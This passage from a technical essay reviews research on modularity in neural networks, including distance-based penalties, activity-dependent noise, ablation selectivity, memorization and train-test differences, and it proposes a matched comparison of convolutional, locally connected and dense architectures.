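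In one experiment, the penalty for a connection straight up to the next layer is 0.1 per unit of weight, while the penalty for one that also crosses half the layer's width is 1.1. Swapping units' positions matters because two units that need to be connected may start far apart, and gradual changes in the weights can't move them closer together. Each unit keeps all its connections when it is swapped, so the network's output stays the same.

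Without the distances, the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty, which never made Filan and colleagues' image classifiers relatively clusterable. Liu and colleagues also found that L1 alone made a network sparse but not modular. When they added distances and swaps, a dense network trained to compute two unrelated formulas split into two parallel parts, each connected only to the inputs it needed.

Their explanation is that the units of an ordinary dense layer are interchangeable, as channels are. The brain doesn't have this symmetry because long nerve fibres use energy and take up space. Adding distances to the artificial network also removes the symmetry there, but local convolution leaves channels interchangeable.

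Making the networks modular also made them less accurate. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 98.5% to 98.0%, but on one formula the error rose about elevenfold, from a very small 0.00012 to a still small 0.0013. The visible modules were also not always independent. Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, and it formed three separate streams. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. They interpret the streams as voters that correct one another's errors. But if each stream could solve the task alone, the remaining two should have stayed accurate. A researcher would therefore have to understand all three streams together to explain an answer.

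They did not compare their method with convolutional networks. They suggest combining the two, because convolution guarantees locality in the input while their penalty encourages it inside the model.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, where a network learns which actions earn rewards. Their agents moved through small grids, for example to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. As the penalty increased, the dense network that chose the actions split into one module for each axis of movement. To test the modules, the researchers replaced all the weights in a module with −50. This reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in one network and up and down moves by 95% in another. With a weaker penalty, the separation was less even. Disabling one module removed 91% of up and down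 moves, but disabling the other removed only 42% of left and right moves.

This is better evidence than a diagram, but the intervention is crude. Large negative weights can suppress an action directly, so the result may show which actions a module connects to rather than which calculations it performs. Reversing the sign of the weights was more informative. In the network where saturation cut up and down moves by 95%, those moves originally led to 37 successes for every failure, but to 103 failures for every success after the reversal. The module must therefore have affected when the agent made those moves, not just how often.

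The task made this separation easy because the network received each object's coordinates as separate numbers, and each action moved the agent along one axis. In Pong, where the agent moves along only one axis, the same method produced a single module. Rewards at the point where modules appeared were 11.4% lower in the two-dimensional obstacle task, 12.5% lower in its three-dimensional version and 0.8% lower in a key-finding task. Images are a harder test because they don't supply a dog's identity and its background as separate inputs.

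### Other ways to train for modules

Distance isn't the only pressure that can separate units. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, assign the inputs and outputs of a layer to groups before training and reward the network for keeping its weights inside them. Their score is

$$C=\frac{\text{sum of squared weights inside groups}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}}$$

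With random weights and $k$ equal groups, the score is about $1/k$. When the researchers applied a clustering algorithm to an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the best score for two groups was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. This agrees with the n-cut results, though n-cut is a different score.

They then trained networks with the reward. It made no lasting difference whether they chose the groups with the clustering algorithm or took the first quarter of the units, the second quarter and so on. This is what one would expect from the symmetry of the units.

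The researchers also ran ablations on the CIFAR-10 network. With only one group switched on, the network could still recognize certain classes, and it could no longer recognize some of them when that group was switched off. For deer, one group was both sufficient and necessary. After the researchers pruned every connection that a class did not need, the ordinary network's circuits contained 61% more weights on average than those of the network with groups.

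The reward clearly changed how this network divided its work. But the CIFAR-10 layer that Golechha and colleagues show is a dense layer in a convolutional network, so the result may not extend to convolutional channels. As with Csordás and colleagues' masks, a group that recognizes deer could be a template for the whole class rather than a reusable part.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) specified no groups in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. They trained dense networks on four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output, and added random noise to every hidden unit. The networks mixed the four signals when the noise was equally strong for all units, but separated into four streams when the noise grew with a unit's activity, as it does in real neurons.

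The reason has to do with what noise costs. If a unit with response $h_j$ has noise with variance proportional to $|h_j|^\alpha$, the extra squared error in a network with one hidden layer is

$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_j |h_j|^\alpha\sum_k W_{kj}^2$$

where $W_{kj}$ is the weight from hidden unit $j$ to output $k$, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha$ = 0, only the squared weights count, and the cost is the same as an L2 penalty. Suppose two linear units carry signals $a$ and $b$ to two outputs, with outgoing weights of 1. The squared weights add up to 2. Now let the units carry the mixtures $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, and let the outgoing weights undo the mixing. The squared weights still add up to 2, so constant noise gives the network no reason to keep the signals apart.

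With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty also depends on $|h_1|+|h_2|$. If only signal $a$ is present and equals 1, this sum is 1 for separate signals and $\sqrt2$ for mixed ones, so separation gives the lower penalty. If both signals equal 1, the sum is 2 for separate signals and $\sqrt2$ for mixed ones, so mixing gives the lower penalty. This matches the paper's finding that a linear network separates its signals under this kind of noise if only one input is active at a time.

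The nonlinear function seems essential to separation when inputs are active together. With noise proportional to activity ($\alpha$ = 2), linear networks stayed mixed, while networks that sharply reduced negative values separated. Functions that level off at high values, such as tanh, produced less separation. This fits the contrast Saha and colleagues found between softplus and tanh networks. The choice of nonlinear function may therefore affect unit-level modularity more than local wiring does, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

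This work also provides another possible explanation for the effect of dropout. Silencing a unit with probability $p$ is like adding noise with an average square of $p\,h^2$, which grows with the unit's activity $h$. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, dropout promoted separate streams. Lange and colleagues had instead attributed its effect to near-copies of units. Both explanations could be true, since Lange and colleagues' networks learned to recognize digits, a task with no independent inputs to separate.

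The pressure works only if there is enough data, and the number of examples needed for separation grew exponentially with the number of independent functions. Qian and colleagues explain that the network has to learn from nearby examples that changing input 2 does not affect output 1, and nearby examples become rare as the number of inputs grows. They estimate that the number of examples needed is proportional to $D\,m^D$ for $D$ functions, where $m$ is the number of points needed along one dimension. With $m$ = 5, going from four functions to eight would multiply the requirement by 1,250. An architecture with the right separation built in avoids this requirement, but its designer has to know that separation beforehand.

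### The comparison nobody seems to have run

Researchers could test whether local wiring itself leads to modules by training dense, locally connected and convolutional networks on the same task, matching them for accuracy and size, and applying the same ablation test to each. No published study seems to have done this. Neyshabur trained all three kinds but measured accuracy rather than modularity. Hod and colleagues ablated groups of units in dense and convolutional networks, but did not match the two and had no locally connected network. Li and Deza compared two branches of a single network, where each branch's role also depends on what the other does.

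Convolutional, locally connected and dense layers are hard to match for size because layers with equal numbers of weights can have very different numbers of units. The convolution in the running example has 36,864 weights and 65,536 units. With the same number of weights, a locally connected layer could have only two channels (9 × 2 × 2 × 1,024 = 36,864, ignoring the border), and a dense layer could have only 192 inputs and 192 outputs. If all three layers had 65,536 units, the dense one would need more than four billion weights. Researchers would therefore have to run the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of weights and once with equal numbers of units (probably on smaller images). A difference that appeared in only one version could be an effect of size.

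The networks also need to be similarly accurate, since a poorly trained one may lack modules simply because it has learned little. Stopping the more accurate network early or giving it less data would equalize accuracy, but either could change how the network divides computation among its parts. A simple task on which all three networks do well would avoid this problem, but it might be too simple for modules to be useful.

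Another approach would start all three from the same solution, since locally connected and dense layers can both reproduce a trained convolution exactly. *Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity* cites d'Ascoli and others (2019), who converted convolutions into dense layers near the end of training and slightly improved accuracy. Researchers could then continue training each version. If the groups of channels broke up only in versions without a particular constraint, that constraint must have been helping to maintain them. This would not show that the constraint created the groups, so researchers would still need to train networks from scratch.

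For the score, let $L_g(t)$ be the accuracy lost on task $t$ after removing group $g$. With tasks $A$ and $B$ and groups $a$ and $b$, a simple measure of double dissociation is

$$S=\min\big(L_a(A)-L_a(B),\;L_b(B)-L_b(A)\big)$$

Suppose removing $a$ lowers performance by 40 points on task $A$ and 5 on task $B$, while removing $b$ lowers it by 30 points on $B$ and 10 on $A$. The differences are 35 and 20, and the score is the smaller one, 20. Using the smaller difference keeps a one-sided effect from counting as a separation. The researchers would choose the groups on one set of images and measure the damage on another. They would also repeat the search in untrained networks and with random groups, since a good enough search can find some difference almost anywhere.

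The networks should lose the same fraction of each layer's units. Both tasks should depend on the whole image, as face and object recognition do, because otherwise a network could get a high score just by processing the left and right halves of the image separately. A separate test on whole channels would apply only to the convolutional network.

A convolutional network with its channels split into two streams would be a useful control. If even that network scored no higher than the others, the test would probably be too insensitive, or the tasks too similar, to detect modules. Repeating the training on images with scrambled pixels would show whether any advantage depends on wiring that matches the structure of the images.

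If all three networks then scored about the same, local wiring would not be the cause of their modules. If the locally connected and convolutional networks both scored higher than the dense one, that would suggest locality was the cause. If only the convolutional network scored higher, that would suggest the cause was weight sharing.

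## What differences between training and test data can show

Researchers comparing the modularity of two networks have to choose which images to score them on. Some of the studies above used training images and others used unseen ones. The train-test difference is the score on unseen data minus the score on training data. If a network's parts look less well separated on new images than on training images, whether that is evidence about the network's inductive bias depends on how the measure uses data.

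### Measures that use no data

The n-cut of Filan and colleagues depends only on the network's weights, so its train-test difference is zero by definition. The zero difference doesn't show that the groups work equally well on new images.

Experiments with random data in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* show that one can learn little about generalization from the n-cut. The researchers trained dense networks on 28 by 28 images of random pixels, each with a random label from 0 to 9, so there was nothing to learn except the individual images. With 60,000 images the networks did no better than guessing, but with 3,000 they memorized every label. The table compares these networks with ones trained on real clothing pictures. All of the networks were trained without dropout, and the n-cuts are for four groups.

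| Training data | Training accuracy | N-cut after pruning | Mean n-cut of shuffled copies | Runs below all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 random images | 10% | 2.093 | 2.081 | 0 of 10 |
| 60,000 random images, 1,000 passes | 10% | 2.082 | 2.082 | 1 of 10 |
| 3,000 random images | 100% | 1.880 | 2.008 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98% | 1.880 | 1.992 | 10 of 10 |

The networks that memorized noise have the same n-cut as the networks trained on pictures of clothing. Yet the clothing networks classify 89% of new pictures correctly, while the memorizing networks do no better than chance on new random images. A low n-cut therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned something general or stored its training set.

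Memorizing alone did not lower the n-cut. Before pruning, the memorizing networks scored 2.464, slightly above the range of 2.3 to 2.45 for untrained networks. The groups appeared only when pruning left the networks to fit the memorized labels with a tenth of their weights. With dropout, the networks failed to memorize the 3,000 images, and only three of ten had lower n-cuts than all their copies. None of these networks was convolutional.

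### Does a more modular network make fewer errors?

A measure without a train-test difference can still be related to generalization across many networks. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino tested this with small dense networks in *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017). Their data combined three unrelated problems, each with its own inputs and outputs. They trained 300 networks with an L1 penalty and grouped units with similar connections. They calculated $Q$ from the number of neighbours each pair of units had in common, because units in the same layer never connect directly.

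In eight of the nine tested combinations of penalty strength and the threshold below which a weight was ignored, networks with a higher $Q$ tended to make smaller errors on test data. The correlation was −0.58 in one typical case, so $Q$ accounted for about a third of the variation in error. The ninth combination showed no relation.

This is what one would expect from a task with three unrelated parts. A connection between the parts can only add error, and it also lowers $Q$. To see what happens when the parts are related, the researchers mixed the first problem's inputs into those of the other two, in a proportion $\alpha$. The correlation between an original input and its mixed counterpart is then

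$$r=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2}}$$

| $\alpha$ | Correlation between inputs, $r$ | Correlation between $Q$ and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | −0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.14 |

The benefit of modularity persisted despite considerable overlap and disappeared only when the inputs were nearly copies of one another. But on real data about Japanese municipalities, including population and number of households, the correlation was only −0.03. Modularity seems to help when the task itself has separate parts, but modular networks do not always generalize better. Watanabe and colleagues did not test convolutional networks, and neighbouring parts of a photograph are usually related.

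### Ablation scores on two sets of images

Ablation scores depend on data because the experimenter has to count mistakes on some set of images. Suppose a researcher silences a group of channels that seems to specialize in one class and gets these results. The numbers are invented.

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the target class | 100% → 40% | 85% → 45% |
| Accuracy on the other classes | 100% → 95% | 85% → 78% |
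| Selectivity | 55 points | 33 points |

Selectivity here is the loss on the target class minus the loss on the others. It is 60 − 5 = 55 points on the training images and 40 − 7 = 33 points on the test images. This 22-point drop looks like a large decrease in modularity.

Part of the difference in selectivity between training and test images comes from the lower accuracy on test images before any ablation. A class that starts at 85% can lose fewer points than one that starts at 100%. If we express each loss as a share of the starting accuracy, selectivity on the test images is 40/85 − 7/85, or about 39%, compared with 55% on the training images. This reduces the difference from 22 points to about 16, or about 17 if we also correct for lucky guesses, assuming ten classes.

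Even the remaining 16 points don't show that the group does a different job on new images. Accuracy measures only whether the right class has the highest score, not by how much. Suppose an ablation always reduces the right class's lead over its closest rival by 2. If every training image has a lead of at least 3, training accuracy stays at 100%. If the leads on correctly classified test images are spread evenly between 0 and 4, half of those images become errors, even though the ablation reduced the lead by the same amount. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the change in the lead along with the change in accuracy.

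Training and test results can also differ because the images show different things. Suppose removing a group of snow channels makes the network misclassify 60% of the ski resort pictures that contain snow and none of those that don't. If 90% of the training pictures of ski resorts contain snow but only half of the test pictures do, accuracy on the class falls by 54 points on the training set and 30 on the test set. That 24-point gap comes entirely from the choice of photographs.

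Measurements are also usually noisier on the test set because it has fewer images. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out images, with 50 per class for ImageNet and 200 per class for scenes. A measured 40-point drop in accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points with 50 images and 3.5 with 200.

For measures that compare extremes, noise can even make a network look more modular on unseen data than on training data. One such measure is Hod and colleagues' class coherence, the gap between the worst-hit and least-hit classes. Suppose an ablation gives every image in ImageNet's thousand classes the same 10% chance of becoming misclassified. With 50 test images per class, the worst-hit class would still appear to lose about 26 percentage points of accuracy, and the least-hit would lose none. With about 1,200 training images per class, the gap would be less than 6 points. Noise alone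 would therefore make the gap about 20 points larger on the test data. Ablating same-sized random groups of units and scoring them on the same images would reveal the problem.

Data also affects an ablation through the value that replaces a channel's response. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared replacing responses with zeros and with their averages in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The averages did significantly more damage, perhaps because many channels are normally silent, like the snow channel whose average was a value it never took. An ablation that uses averages should use the same ones for training and test images, because otherwise the two scores come from different ablations.

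### Memorizing networks are easier to damage

Memorization is the most obvious reason for a network to behave differently on training images than on test images. Morcos and colleagues studied how memorization changes the effects of ablation by shuffling some or all of the labels in a dataset, which forces a network to memorize the affected images. They trained a dense network on MNIST and two convolutional networks, an 11-layer one on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

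They then silenced more and more units in random order and recorded accuracy on the *training* images, since a network trained on shuffled labels has no meaningful test accuracy. In the convolutional networks a unit was a whole channel, and they silenced only channels in the last three layers. In all three architectures, networks that had memorized shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels, although more shuffling did not always mean more damage. Adding random noise to every unit had a similar effect in the two architectures where they tried it, the dense network and the smaller convolutional one.

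One proposed explanation is that storing a list of arbitrary labels takes more capacity than storing a general rule, so a network that memorizes relies on more of its units. Suppose we silence ten of a layer's 100 units at random. If the network relies on five of the 100, there is a 58% chance that none of those five is silenced. If it relies on 50, the chance that none of them is silenced is about 0.06%.

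Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so the researchers also trained 200 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels. The five that generalized best withstood ablation better than the five that generalized worst. The networks differed in learning rate as well as random starting weights, so the learning rate may have affected both generalization and robustness to ablation. In another set of 192 convolutional networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy. Researchers can therefore use robustness to ablation to predict a network's test accuracy without held-out data.

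Dropout can hide the difference between networks that memorize and networks that don't. In dense networks trained with dropout, accuracy hardly changed until the fraction of units silenced exceeded the fraction dropped during training. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the memorizing networks. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorizing network can withstand dropout by making just enough copies of each piece of information, which is consistent with the near-copies that Lange and colleagues found. An ablation that removes only a few units could therefore miss the difference.

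Silencing units in random order shows how many units a network can lose and still work, but it doesn't measure modularity because it doesn't show whether different units serve different classes. A network could be fragile because it has many specialized parts, or because every unit contributes to every class.

Memorization could also raise or lower a selectivity score on the training set, so the sign of a train-test difference doesn't show whether the network memorized training images. If a group stores details of individual training images from many classes, silencing it will reduce training accuracy on all those classes, and the group will look less selective than it does on new images. If it stores details from only one class, it will look more selective.

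A difference between training and test data doesn't explain the dispute over selective channels. Zhou and colleagues used held-out images. Morcos and colleagues are known for their results on training accuracy, but they used the loss on test data when they compared selectivity with importance.

### Choosing on one set and scoring on another

Researchers often also use data to choose the group or mask, which creates a difference of its own. Suppose a network has 100 candidate groups, all with a true selectivity of 20 points, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The best score among the 100 will be about 32.5 on average. When the researcher measures the winning group on new images, its expected score is 20 again. The score drops by 12.5 points because the search picked the group with the largest positive error, not because of memorization or any change in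 how the network works.

That is a good reason to report the score on new images, as Bau and colleagues and Prince and colleagues did. It also makes the drop a poor measure of anything in the network. To learn about the network, one would choose the group using one part of the training data, then score it on another part and on unseen data. Neither score would benefit from the choice, so comparing them would isolate the effect of having trained on the images.

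Csordás and colleagues deliberately used training and test sets that differ in kind. Their dataset was SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In one version of the task, the training set contains "jump" only by itself, while other verbs also appear in combinations. The test set contains combinations with "jump". Networks usually do badly on such tests, either because they have learned no general rule or because they have too little evidence that "jump" follows the same rule as other verbs.

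To separate these explanations, Csordás and colleagues first trained a recurrent network and a transformer on a random sample of all kinds of command, so the networks had already learned to handle "jump" in combinations. They then froze the weights and trained a mask on the restricted set. The masked networks did much worse on the combinations missing from that set. In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the output layer's weights for the "jump" action. They reason that if one rule handled "twice" for every verb, the mask would have kept it, because the restricted set still contained "walk twice". They conclude that the networks use separate weights for particular combinations.

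They found the same pattern in a transformer trained on five types of mathematics problems, including sorting numbers and solving linear equations. They trained the network on problems of all difficulties but trained the mask only on easy ones, then tested the masked network on hard ones. Accuracy fell on all five types. The size of the fall is difficult to interpret because the hard sets also contain some easy problems, so a network could fail every hard problem and still score above zero.

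These results are good evidence that some weights matter only for the missing examples, but weaker evidence against a general rule, because the mask's penalty favours whatever solution needs the fewest weights. A network might contain both a general route for "jump" and a shortcut that works only when the word stands alone. The mask could keep the shortcut and discard the general route on the restricted set, even though the full network uses the general route for everything else.

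The experiments also use test examples that are both new and of a different kind. Measuring four scores would separate the effects of these two changes. Suppose a mask trained on easy problems scored 98% on those problems, 96% on new easy ones, 60% on hard problems from the network's training set and 58% on new hard ones. Switching to new problems would then lower the score by only 2 points, while switching from easy to hard problems would lower it by 38.

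Neither the SCAN nor the mathematics experiments used a convolutional network. The CIFAR-10 experiments described earlier did, but Csordás and colleagues compared every mask with the control mask on the same validation images. The losses they found therefore come from leaving out a class, not from a difference between training and test data.

### Which inputs should a measure use?

If modularity depends on the inputs, anyone measuring it has to choose which inputs to use. Researchers have debated this choice informally in connection with a proposal to measure how much information the parts of a network exchange, instead of how large the weights between them are. Measuring that exchange requires running the network on some set of inputs.

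There is disagreement about whether to use training data or data from the intended use, and both positions are reasonable because they suit different questions. Training data are appropriate for studying how modules form, because training shaped the network to work on exactly those inputs. The frequencies in the training set are then the relevant ones and need not be treated as an estimate of anything else. To judge whether one can rely on the modules, it is better to use data from the intended use, since the training set is itself a sample from a larger population of possible images, and that population determines how the network will behave in use.

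Another suggestion is to measure the modules while feeding the network random noise and setting some of its units to artificial values. If the modules matched those found with real images, the choice of inputs would matter much less. This would be a severe test for a convolutional network, since noise lacks the extended edges and shapes that later channels tend to detect. Many of those channels might hardly respond, so connections that matter on photographs would appear unused.

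The choice also has a technical side. A common way to estimate shared information is to sort each channel's responses into a number of levels and count how often each pair of levels occurs together. With limited data, this estimate is too high even for two completely unrelated channels. If the channels have $k$ and $l$ levels and there are $n$ images, the excess is approximately

$$\frac{(k-1)(l-1)}{2n\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

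With ten levels each, the bias is about 0.001 bits for 50,000 images but 0.058 bits for 1,000. A researcher comparing a large training set with a small test set would therefore find more communication between parts, and so less modularity, on the test set, even though the network was the same. Using the same number of images from each set removes this bias from the comparison.

Two parts of a network can also share information without exchanging it. A grass channel and a cow channel tend to respond to the same photographs even if neither influences the other, and on test images of cows in barns the connection between them would seem to vanish. Resampling one part and recording how the other changes would remove this coincidental correlation, but the resampled values have to come from some dataset, so researchers would still have to choose which inputs to use.

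### From a difference to an inductive bias

It is reasonable to connect train-test differences with inductive bias, because training directly constrains a network only on the training examples. Its behaviour on other images depends on which of the many possible solutions it learned, and so on its inductive bias. If silencing a group has the same selective effect on new images as on training images, the bias must have favoured a solution whose parts generalise beyond the training set.

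This argument is sound, but the bias comes from the whole learning system, and studying a single network isn't enough to tell whether the wiring or something else caused it.

For the claim that local wiring favours modules, the level of selectivity matters more than the difference between training and test data. A bias towards modularity should show up as higher selectivity among networks that fit the training data equally well. The difference only shows whether the parts keep their roles on new data. For instance, a network with a selectivity of 20 points on both sets has no difference, while the network in the invented example falls from 55 to 33 but is still the more modular of the two, even on unseen images.

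To credit locality even with that narrower effect, researchers would need to compare the difference between architectures. If $M$ is the modularity score, the quantity of interest is

$$C=\left(M^{\text{conv}}_{\text{test}}-M^{\text{conv}}_{\text{train}}\right)-\left(M^{\text{dense}}_{\text{test}}-M^{\text{dense}}_{\text{train}}\right)$$

If the score fell from 50 to 42 in convolutional networks and from 55 to 33 in dense ones, $C$ would be +14 points, meaning that the convolutional networks' modules carried over better to new images.

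Morcos et al., Watanabe et al. and Csordás et al. did not make this comparison. Morcos et al. came closest, since they ablated both dense and convolutional networks. But they trained the dense network on MNIST and the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so any difference between the architectures could be due to the datasets.

The networks would have to match each other in accuracy on both sets, as in the matched comparison described earlier. Otherwise $C$ could be positive just because the convolutional networks start with higher test accuracy. Matching accuracy isn't quite enough for masks, because Csordás and colleagues found that the share of weights two tasks have in common changes with network size, even among networks large enough to solve both tasks. They also found that networks too small for their task tend to share more.

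The comparison would also need many training runs, because results vary between networks with the same architecture. Suppose the train-test difference has a standard deviation of 8 points between runs of the same architecture. With five runs of each, the standard error of $C$ is about 5 points, so a true effect of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would take about 40 runs of each architecture. Adding test images would make each network's score more precise but would not reduce the variation between networks.

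Training on random labels would show how much apparent modularity memorization can produce. If all the labels are random, accuracy on new images is at chance before and after the ablation, so the test score is about zero, and subtracting the training score from it just gives the training score with its sign reversed. Shuffling half of the labels would be more informative, because the researcher could then score the correctly labelled and mislabelled training images separately. If silencing a group made the network fail both on real dogs and on trucks and ships it had memorized as "dog", the group would support the label regardless of what the picture shows. If the network failed only on the real dogs, the group would depend on something that dogs have in common. Convolutional and dense networks might differ in how often each result occurs.

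Scrambling the pixels, as Deza and colleagues did, would test whether locality itself is responsible. Scrambling should not change the dense network's average scores on the training or test set, so any change there would roughly indicate how much noise there is. If the convolutional network's modules carried over to new images better than the dense network's only when the pixels were in their proper places, that advantage would depend on local wiring. If the advantage remained after scrambling, something else about the convolutional network would have to explain it, such as its smaller number of free weights.
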